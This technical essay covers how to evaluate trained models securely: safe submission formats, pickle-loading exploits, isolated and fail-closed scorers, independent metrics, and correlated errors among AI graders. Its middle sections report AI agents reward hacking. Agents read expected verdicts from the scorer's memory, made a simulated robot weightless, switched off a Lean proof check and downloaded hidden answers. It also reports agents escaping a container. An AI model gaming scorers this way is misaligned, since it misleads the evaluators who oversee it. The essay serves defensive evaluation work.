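A training team can give the evaluator its model's predictions, the model's weights, a runnable program, or access to the model through an interface. These options differ in what the evaluator can learn and in what can go wrong.

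| What the training side provides | What the evaluator can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Whether the answers to a fixed set of inputs are right | Another model, or a person, may have produced them |
| Weights as plain numbers | How one identified model does on inputs the training side has never seen | The model may be a substitute, or may have trained on the test |
| Runnable code | The same, including for models of unusual design | The code can read or change anything within its reach |
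| Access through an interface | Answers to new inputs, with no files crossing | The training side sees every input and can change the model at any time |

Predictions are the safest to receive, because the evaluator only has to read a file. In a SplitBench chess task, the agent writes its chosen moves to a file, and the grader compares them with the right ones without running anything. Reading a file still carries some risk. In one early SplitBench conversion, the grader allocated as much memory as a number in the submission specified, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. Predictions are also weak evidence about a model, because the evaluator must give the training side the photographs, and a person could label all 1,000 in under three hours at ten seconds each.

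With the weights, the evaluator can run the model on photographs that never leave the evaluation side, and rerun it if a result looks odd. The evaluator can't tell from the weights where they came from, so Rank and colleagues also needed a judge to look for swapped models.

A model needs settings as well as weights to run, and those settings affect its score. Rank and colleagues fixed the format of the test prompts so that agents could improve scores only by training. In that format, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%, apparently because it often failed to answer in the required form. A team that could choose the format could have raised that score without training. The evaluator should therefore supply the format and as many of the other settings as possible, and inspect the rest. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model that the evaluation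 script could not load until the agent added a missing configuration file, so a rule allowing only weights to enter the evaluation environment would have rejected honest work.

Accepting runnable code gives the evaluator the most flexibility, but it also gives the submitter the most opportunity to manipulate the score. One agent that Zheng and colleagues studied had to write a program for marking mathematics answers. When the scorer called the program, it searched the scorer's memory of pending function calls and read off the expected verdict. Another agent had to plan movements for a simulated two-legged robot. Its program changed the scorer's description of the robot to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would satisfy the physics. In both cases, the manipulation happened after the agent had stopped working, when its code ran on the evaluation side.

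If the evaluator queries the model through an interface, the developer does not have to hand over the weights. But the evaluator cannot take a checksum of a model on someone else's machine, so without special hardware to verify which model is running, the evaluator cannot confirm that the answers come from the model the developer plans to release. The training side can also record the questions, so a test set is no longer held out after one use.

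### Why loading a model can run a program

Some files that store model weights are programs, although the weights themselves are only numbers. *DITTO* (2026) divides these file formats into *code-based* ones, which store instructions for rebuilding a model, and *data-based* ones, which store values in a fixed layout.

The best-known code-based format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving an object to a file. As *PickleBall* (2025) explains, the loader is a small virtual machine that reads instructions from the file one at a time and keeps intermediate results in a stack. Many of the instructions rebuild numbers, text and lists, but others make the loader import a Python function and call it with arguments from the file. Python allows this because a machine-learning library, for example, may need to call a function that turns stored bytes back into an array of weights. An attacker can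 instead name a function that runs system commands. The loader then executes the attacker's command while it is still opening the file, before the evaluator has shown the model any photographs.

According to the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki in *BC-Breaking Change*, the ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training put exploits of this kind into checkpoints. The same exploit works against an evaluator who loads a submitted checkpoint on the machine that holds the answer key. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could not match 43% of the exploits they studied to any enabling weakness on their list. In about a fifth of their notes on the unmatched exploits, they describe a scorer that opened the agent's file with pickle or something similar.

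Safetensors, the most widely used alternative, stores no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a header followed by the raw numbers. For the classifier's last layer, the header might record which 20,480 bytes of the file hold a 10 by 512 array of four-byte numbers. The loader copies those bytes into memory, and the file specifies no function for it to call. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the header is limited to 100 MB so that a malformed one cannot use up the machine's memory.

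Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but monthly downloads of pickle models there still rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a study that *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites. PyTorch's ordinary checkpoints are pickle files, but since version 2.6 its loader has refused by default to call any function that is not on a short list of approved ones. This restriction reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, through which a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in the restricted loader and perhaps run code. The documentation for *torch.load*, PyTorch's loading function, still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

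Data-based formats can also be unsafe. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, further distinguish files that hold only weights from files that describe a complete model. A complete description specifies the model's layers and operations, and the loader acts on it, so an attacker may be able to make the loader do something harmful even when the file is plain text. Digregorio and colleagues looked for such flaws in tools that advertise secure loading and found six previously undisclosed ones, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library.

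For an ordinary classifier, the evaluator can avoid most of the risk of running the training team's code by keeping a separate copy of the code that defines the network and accepting only the weights. If the training team has invented a new kind of network, the evaluator also needs the team's code for it, and must then run untrusted code even if the weight file is safe.

### Scoring when the submission may be hostile

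A scorer that runs submitted code should be designed as if that code controls its entire environment. SplitBench's grader sits outside that environment and accepts only a short, strictly formatted result from it. Each test, or group of tests that belongs together, also gets a fresh environment, because code run in one test could otherwise tamper with another. For example, one original task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. Its tests ran both versions in the same environment, so the Python version could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the expected answer.

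The scorer must also *fail closed*, which means treating a crash, a timeout or malformed output as a failure. If a scorer assumes success unless a test reports a problem, a submission that crashes the tests before they report anything will pass. A bug can cause this as easily as a deliberate attack. In five of the 18 cases where SplitBench and an original grader disagreed, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed.

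SplitBench treats any error inside the environment that runs the submission as a wrong answer, because the submission could have caused it. If the fault lies in the surrounding infrastructure, SplitBench voids the attempt instead of scoring it. Honest work will sometimes fail under this rule. SplitBench rejected seven attempts outright because they contained a type of file link that two of its conversions should have allowed but didn't. But a mistake that fails a good model is more likely to be corrected than one that passes a bad model, because the team has good reason to complain about the first and may never notice the second.

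The next step is to collect the score, which is easy to get wrong because test programs normally write their results to a log or report. The standard SWE-bench scorer reads the result from a test log. According to a comment in its code, a submission could print the lines that signal a pass, and the scorer catches this only if the test command also ends with an error. *BOBA* instead has its scorer capture the results in memory, and runs the tests under an account with few privileges. For the classifier, a program on the evaluation side should count the correct guesses and send the total directly to whoever records it.

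Reading the score from a trusted source can stop an attack that began earlier. Zheng and colleagues traced 110 exploits that entered through one weakness and succeeded through another. In 24 of the steps between weaknesses, an agent used its control of a scoring file to reach a score that the evaluator read from an untrusted source. In another 21, control of a scoring file led to a failure that counted as a pass. An evaluator who has overlooked a writable file may therefore still get the right score if the scorer does not count failures as passes and the score comes from a source that the agent cannot alter.

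Once the evaluation side has recorded the score, it destroys the environment and selects which results, if any, to send to the training side. SplitBench sends results only to the person or team running the evaluation. Any information sent back to the training side, even a single number, can influence the next model.

### What each kind of isolation removes

To find out which protections matter most, Zheng and colleagues started from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. They selected runs with complete records and had three annotators review each one, which produced a collection of 456 labelled runs. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes. The collection includes runs in which somebody had prompted the agent to look for exploits, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

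The 419 episodes came from 178 *task packages*, each containing the instructions, environment and tests for one task. For every episode, Zheng and colleagues asked whether a given protection, used alone, would have made the route impossible. They counted a package as protected on a condition only if the protection would have done so in every episode that broke that condition.

| Protection, used alone | Exposed packages that it protects |
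|---|---|
| Separate scoring environment | 82% to 95% on each of four conditions: hidden data, scoring files, declared files and source of the score |
| Unprivileged user account for the agent | About half on hidden data and on scoring files |
| Scoring files hidden until scoring begins | Most of those that a separate environment protects on hidden data |
| Task files made read-only | A third on scoring files |
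| Limits on what the agent can ask of the operating system | 2% |
| Network blocked | 2% |

A separate scoring environment is clearly the best single measure, and it was the only one that closed any of the routes involving leftovers and released logs. Where a second environment is impractical, the two partial measures, hiding scoring files and making task files read-only, are still worth having because they take little work.

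The figures probably overstate how well all six measures work, because nobody ran the agents again. A recorded exploit that a separate environment would have blocked counts as removed, even though the agent might have found another way in. Houlamy and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeng and colleagues that did let agents look for one. They moved the scorer of a set of Terminal-Bench tasks to a separate container and repeatedly strengthened it, but an attacker that could read the scoring code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. In that setup, the container that ran the agent's code still produced the verdict. A separate scoring environment protects much less if the submission runs in it alongside the answers. The collection is also narrow, since 146 of the 178 packages come from Terminal-Bench 3 and the whole set covers only 96 distinct tasks.

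The figure for operating-system limits is 2% because most of the agents never tried to break out of their containers. The benchmark had already given them the access they needed. Houlamy and colleagues make the same point about virtual machines, which isolate programs more strongly than containers do but would not stop most known attacks on scoring. Strong isolation is still needed against agents that do try to break out. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents used a known flaw in Linux to act outside their container and take full control of the host machine.

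The 2% figure for blocking the network should be interpreted with more caution. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to the exploits in their collection being local. The agents mostly worked on tasks whose tests, answers or simulated services were accessible on the same machine, so few needed the internet to cheat. The counting rule lowers the figure further, since a package with one downloaded answer and one local exploit of the same kind counts as unprotected.

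By contrast, agents in both PostTrainBench and Dreadnode's audit of Cybench cheated most often by going to the internet. Agents in a training run have hours to find and use a published test set, and they may also turn to the internet once the evaluator has blocked local ways to cheat. A network block is therefore probably worth far more than 2% in protecting a training pipeline, at least if the test data is online. During evaluation, a block also keeps submitted code from sending the held-out photographs elsewhere for use in the next training run.

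None of the six measures helped with scorers that pass a failed run or with criteria that do not match the purpose of the task. Both faults lie in how the scorer interprets a result, so moving the scorer to another machine does not fix them.

BenchShield is meant to catch some of the exploits that isolation doesn't prevent. Before a run, it traces how an agent could influence the score through the task package. Depending on the benchmark, this found 77% to 100% of the complete exploit routes that annotators had identified, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack, an earlier automated auditor. During a run, it records which files crossed the isolation boundary, what the scorer read and where the score came from, and it sends any evidence that needs interpretation to AI reviewers. In a test on 144 runs, it gave no verdict on 18 and was right about 96% of the rest. It never certified a run that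 contained a deliberate exploit, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs.

An AI model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The sample was only 40 runs, so the exact figure may not mean much. Still, a transcript can show an agent editing a test file without showing whether the scorer used that file, so published rates of cheating that depend mainly on transcripts are probably less certain than they look.

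### Full marks from an isolated scorer

Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 show how an agent can get full marks from a scorer that it never touched.

In the first case, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The agent could submit changes to the proof's source code, which could also contain settings for the checker. It submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off part of the check. The scorer applied the changes in its own environment, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave full marks. The scorer could refuse submissions that use this setting, but Zheng and colleagues argue that this would treat only one symptom. The more general remedy is to keep everything that controls the checker on the evaluation side and accept only the proof from the agent.

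In the second run, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The file had the right name and layout, was transferred in the permitted way and passed all ten tests. Another agent did the same task honestly from the records and received the same score. The scorer could not have distinguished the honest work from the copied answers using the files alone. Blocking network access or keeping the answers unpublished would have prevented the cheating.

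Weak tests are a more common reason for an undeserved pass than flaws in the isolation. Houlamy and colleagues told an AI attacker to pass SplitBench's 180 converted tasks without solving them. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker could read all the scoring code but not the answers, and SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited tests that were too loose and none exploited a flaw in the isolation. One task asked for the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

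## What an independently written metric catches, and when both versions fail together

Isolation keeps the training side from changing the scoring code, but it also preserves any mistakes already in the code. To find them, the evaluation side compares the pipeline's metric with a separately written one on the same guesses. This comparison misses a *common failure*, in which two separately written programs share a fault and give the same wrong answer. Experiments on software reliability show that common failures occur much more often than they would by chance.

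### Building the second metric

The work starts with a written specification that defines what the score means but lets each programmer decide how to compute it. Even accuracy needs one, because the developers of the photograph classifier have to decide whether a tie between two categories counts as a wrong guess, and whether a photograph that crashes the model counts as wrong or is left out of the total. If the specification leaves such a point open, the two programs may disagree for no important reason, or both programmers may make the same convenient choice without anyone noticing.

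A 1986 experiment in software reliability offers a good procedure for the next stage. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program from one specification. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in that specification, so Knight and Leveson could correct them beforehand. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. They emailed questions, and when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, every student received the answer. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

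Keeping a second metric independent means that its author never sees the pipeline's scoring code, but the author should still be able to question whoever decides what the score is for. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because the company would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is itself a defence against mistaken requirements.

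Two metrics written independently can still share a fault. If both call the same library function to pick the model's top category, they will handle ties the same way. They can also share the quirks of a programming language. Two people working separately in Python could easily both write a comparison that accepts the object from Fetanat's audit that is equal to anything. A second metric that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 9 as a guess would reject that object.

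Taking the second metric's answer key from the original source protects against later edits but not against mistakes in the original labels. If 20 photographs of dogs were originally labelled as wolves, both metrics will mark "dog" as wrong for all 20.

Before anyone relies on the second metric, its author should run it on made-up guesses whose correct score is obvious. The table assumes 100 photographs of each of the ten kinds and a specification that counts ties, crashes and missing guesses as wrong.

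| Made-up guesses | Correct score | Fault that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Right category ranked first every time | 100% | Answer key out of step with the photographs |
| Right category ranked second every time | 0% | Credit for near misses |
| 800 right, 42 wrong, 158 missing | 80% | Division by the number of guesses instead of 1,000 |
| All ten categories tied every time | 0% | Ties going to the first category, which gives 10% |
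| Crashes on 200 photographs, right on the rest | 80% | Crashes counting as passes |

The evaluators should then deliberately break one of the metrics and check that the comparison reveals the fault. For example, they could make one program skip the last incomplete batch, so that it drops the final 40 of 1,000 photographs when the batch size is 64. The percentage would barely change, and two teams comparing only their final scores would probably attribute the difference to rounding. Comparing the programs' results for each photograph exposes the fault, as well as errors that cancel out in the total, such as ten wrong passes and ten wrong fails. A high detection rate on planted faults is only partly reassuring, because the comparison may still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

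### Bugs depend on chance, tampering on access

Two independently written metrics protect well against bugs, but not against tampering if a training agent can edit both. A trusted score computed from an untouched copy of the original code, like Atinafu and Cohen's, exposes any later edit but repeats every bug in the original.

To judge the protection against bugs, an evaluator has to estimate how likely two authors are to make the same mistake. Protection against tampering depends much less on probability than on whether one person, program or agent can access both versions, or something that both depend on. The two versions usually share more dependencies than is obvious, including libraries, the language installation, any account that can approve changes to both programs, and any AI agent that writes both. The malicious code in LiteLLM, for example, could have altered two Python metrics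 on the same machine however differently their authors had written them.

### A precedent from software security

Security researchers have worked out in detail how one program can expose tampering in another. Their example is the compiler, which turns human-readable source code into an executable. In a lecture, Ken Thompson showed that an attacker could alter a compiler so that it inserts a secret password into the login program and reinserts its own hidden code whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. Someone could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong.

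David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, developed a test for this attack from a brief suggestion by Henry Spencer. Take a suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and an unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, where an earlier copy of A compiled S to produce A, the test runs as follows:

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable. An altered compiler can pass this step, because it puts its hidden code back in.
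2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. B should behave as S prescribes, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code differently.
3. Compile S with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden code, then A and B are both faithful translations of S and produce the same output from the same input, so C is identical to A. If A does contain hidden code, nothing would have caused T to put that code into B, so B does not put it into C, and C does not match A.

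The test works only if T can compile S, the compiler that S describes always produces the same output from the same input, and the machine and the comparison program are trustworthy. T may be slow, faulty or even malicious, provided that nothing hidden in it affects this test. A pass shows only that the executable matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to know whether it is harmless.

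Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Other developers later applied it to the compiler in GNU Mes, a project for building an operating system from a small trusted starting point. They got identical results on three Linux-based systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared a compiler family and many other components.

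Much of this carries over to metrics. The attacker has to corrupt both programs, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. The second program can be slow and plain, which makes it easier to check, and its owner can keep it secret. A metric comparison is less clear-cut, though, because two honest scores can differ slightly when the model runs on different machines, and someone has to interpret the difference. It also has a similar limitation, since two metrics that agree may both correctly implement a bad specification.

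### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Hidden code gets into two unrelated compilers only if someone puts it in both, but ordinary mistakes can appear in both without any coordination. Engineers long hoped that separate authors would make different mistakes, and N-version programming is based on that hope. Several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

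Knight and Leveson's experiment tested that assumption. The students' programs read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and any difference from the results of a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

Of the 27 versions, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

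The students came from two universities on opposite sides of the United States, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the shared faults would be easy to repeat in a metric. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student remembered only one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

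Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to their own later experiment, in which they removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

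Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published a failure rate. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, whose team included one of the critics, had also tested independence and rejected it. The reply is convincing on the narrow point that failures were not independent.

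The critics argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a control system which produces no usable output has also failed. The critics' objection has more force for metrics than it had for aircraft, because two different wrong scores still alert the evaluator to a problem. This helps when a metric marks each answer out of 100, but not when the verdict is simply right or wrong, because two metrics that misjudge the same answer must then give the same verdict.

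Knight and Leveson's results are fairly encouraging for an independently written metric, although their experiment is usually cited against writing programs twice. Their counts imply that a randomly chosen version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be only 0.4. Still, the second version was right on about 98% of the inputs on which the first failed. One weak program raises this average, because it accounted for half of all failures and mostly failed alone. Littlewood and colleagues note that majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate about tenfold, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

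The dispute was heated because the most critical aircraft software must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level of reliability. A metric can be much less reliable and still be useful. If it misjudges one photograph in 1,000, the score moves by 0.1 percentage points, and a person can check a sample by hand.

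### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the pattern by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, without assuming that the programmers influenced one another. Let θ(x) be the share of programs that would fail on input x, out of all the programs people might write from a specification.

A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability m, the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Now choose two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives the overall chance that both fail, which is the mean of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so:

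P(both fail) = m² + variance of θ(x)

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be m², where m is the average probability that a version fails. Differences in difficulty between inputs add the variance of that failure probability to m². The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so a low failure rate is not evidence that the versions fail independently.

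Suppose that half of all versions fail on each input in a hard 1%, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If two versions failed independently, they would both fail on 0.5% squared, or 0.0025%, of inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 100 times higher, because any input that makes one version fail must be a hard one, and the other version then has a 50% chance of failing too.

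For the classifier, the hard 1% might be ten photographs on which the model's top two categories tie. If half of all programmers mishandle ties, each metric gives the wrong result for five of these photographs on average, and both are wrong on the same photograph 2.5 times on average. In practice, there is a one in four chance that both programmers mishandle ties and the two metrics give the same wrong result for all ten. Otherwise, they share no errors. Adding a test case with ties fixes the problem with far less work than writing a third metric.

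Adding versions helps, but slowly. In one example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee find that a majority vote among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold. If the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, when five would be enough under independence. On any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

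These formulas describe averages over all the programs people might write. A particular pair may share no faults or nearly all of them, as the pair from Virginia and California did. An evaluator with two metrics should test those two rather than rely on the average.

### Choosing different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, A and B, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. The formula becomes:

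P(both fail) = (mean failure rate of A) × (mean failure rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, so in principle two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the hard inputs in the earlier case are ties and half are oddly formatted category names. Programs written by method A fail on 80% of the ties and 20% of the odd names, and programs written by method B do the reverse. Each program still fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs written by the same method both fail on 0.34% of all inputs, while two written by different methods both fail on 0.16%. Mixing the methods cuts joint failures by about half, but they are still 64 times as frequent as they would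 be if the programs failed independently.

Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect some benefit from different methods, but currently see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. In Knight and Leveson's data, the correlation between the two universities' difficulties was positive. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a very different method may just be worse. If programs written with method B fail often enough on everything, a pair written with method A is more reliable than a mixed pair.

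Two implementations of a metric can differ in method as well as programming language. One program might score the model's raw numerical ratings while the other reads its final answers as text. A person marking 200 photographs by hand is slower than either program but unlikely to make the same rounding error.

### When AI models write the metric or do the grading

N-version programming used to be too expensive for most uses outside safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create, and that people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. Measurements of shared faults in AI-written metrics seem to be scarce, but Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how versions from one language model can fail together, because they come from one narrow population. If the language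 model misreads a clause of the specification 90% of the time, 81% of pairs will share the misreading, however many versions are written.

There is better evidence on the answers models give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of them. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although neither company has described any direct link between the models. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so better models may make worse checks on one another. The models in that study are old now, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to agree less.

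*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked, but it still shows that a majority vote adds little when models share misconceptions.

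If n graders are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at r, a standard formula equates their average to that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent graders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.3.

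Panels of AI graders appear to have the same weakness, although grading is a different task from forecasting. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of such panels titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula above, nine graders are equivalent to two independent graders when their errors correlate at about 0.44.

This matters wherever no exact answer key exists, as with essays or medical advice, because the AI grader is the metric. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, it used the previous model, Opus 4.7, to summarise training transcripts and score how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that these judgments might inherit the older model's biases. It also tested whether the grader gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that this favouritism had little effect on the scores.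 But a grader that ignores the label can still miss an error because it would have made the same one. Models from the same family share much of their training, so agreement between them may show only that they reason alike. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran some tests of their own, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

A grader from another company is therefore useful but not enough, because some unrelated models agree closely on wrong answers. Using a different method should help more. For medical advice, a program could check the stated doses against a reference table while a doctor marks a random sample of 100 answers. The doctor's marks can also be used to measure how much two AI graders' mistakes overlap. If each grader misjudges ten of the 100 answers, the expected number of shared mistakes is one if their errors are independent. If they share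 six, each grader will miss most of the other's mistakes.

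## Comparing the reported score with the trusted one

A trusted score below the reported score does not prove tampering, because two untampered programs can compute the same metric by different rules, and a model can give different answers when rerun. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by scoring one saved set of answers with both metrics and then examining the items they score differently.

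### Why honest metrics disagree

Two implementations of the same metric can give different scores for the same output. BLEU, for many years the main metric in machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in a computer's translation also appear in a human translation. A program must first split both texts into words, and programs do this differently. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system and varied only how the text was prepared. From German to English, the score rose from 31.2 to 33.0 when Post switched from a common outside tool to the rules built into the official scoring script. From English to Russian, the same switch lowered the score from 33.3 to 32.0, so adding a constant could not convert one kind of score into the other. Many published improvements at the time were smaller than these differences.

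Post also showed how an honest mistake could inflate a score. Translation systems of that period often replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher did the same to the reference, the placeholders would match, and the English-to-Finnish score would rise from 22.2 to 25.4. To prevent this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a program that fetches the reference itself, splits it by fixed rules and prints its settings next to the score. SacreBLEU scores are comparable because everyone runs the same code, but this also means that SacreBLEU can't serve as an independent check on a pipeline that already uses it.

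In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower there than in its own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that score models on the same MMLU questions.

| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
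| The benchmark's original code | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM, from Stanford | The most probable next token, even if it is not one of the four letters | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| LM Evaluation Harness, early 2023 version | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B in the first two rows and loses to it in the third. The harness also gave the weakest of these models a higher score than the other programs did, so it wasn't simply stricter. The three programs also worded the questions slightly differently, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. The harness's developers soon changed it to match the original code, so these scores are out of date.

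It still matters whether a model is scored by its probabilities or by its written answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. On one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by its probabilities and 45.7% by its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

Berriche and colleagues also found that scores differed when they rescored the same text. RedSage-Bench reports several metrics without designating one as the official score. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the right answer exactly, and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with it. On a task from CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It therefore scored 100.0% when only readable answers were counted, and 0.2% when all the questions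 were.

These are extreme cases. Among the models affected by a change of extraction rule, the median shift was 1.3 points, which is still enough to start an argument about whether somebody has tampered with a score.

Better documentation would prevent some of these arguments. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, and could not reconstruct 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. The paper for the CyberMetric benchmark specifies that the model should choose its words partly at random, but the released script in effect always takes the most probable word. For the model Primus-Merged, this difference changed whether 274 of the 500 answers were right and moved the score by 40 points. An evaluator who followed the paper would have disagreed with a developer who ran the script, even though both were honest.

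A program can also work as its author intended and still give wrong results on a particular dataset. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of faults in evaluation software, describes a scorer for BBQ, a test of social bias, that relies on the "unknown" answers being at fixed positions. On a dataset with a different distribution of answers, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without warning. The study recommends checking results against an independent reference whenever someone uses such software outside its original configuration.

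### Scoring the same answers twice

Berriche and colleagues distinguish between rescoring saved outputs and generating new ones. Rescoring isolates the effect of the metric because nothing else changes. Generating new outputs introduces other differences, because the model may sample its words at random or receive the question in a different format, and even running it on a different machine can change some answers.

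*dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, gives a rough idea of how much scores differ without manipulation when people generate new outputs. It compares results from a rewritten evaluation program with 18 published scores for the same models. The median gap was about two points, but two programming results differed by about 13 points, which the paper attributes to different choices in generating or processing the answers. A two-point gap is therefore unremarkable after a fresh run, but if the two scores come from identical saved answers, it always has a specific cause that someone can find.

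For the photograph classifier, the evaluator should run the frozen model once on the evaluation side's own 1,000 photographs and save the guesses. The evaluator then scores those guesses with the trusted metric and with a copy of the pipeline's metric. The copy is untrusted code, so it should run in a disposable environment with no access to the trusted result. The table compares these two scores with the reported score for each of the four ways a true 80% can become a reported 95%.

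| Route to 95% | Reported score | Pipeline's metric on the fresh guesses | Trusted metric on the same guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited metric code | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Overwritten result file | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Hard photographs missing from the pipeline's list | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Held-out answers used in training | 95% | 95% | 95% |

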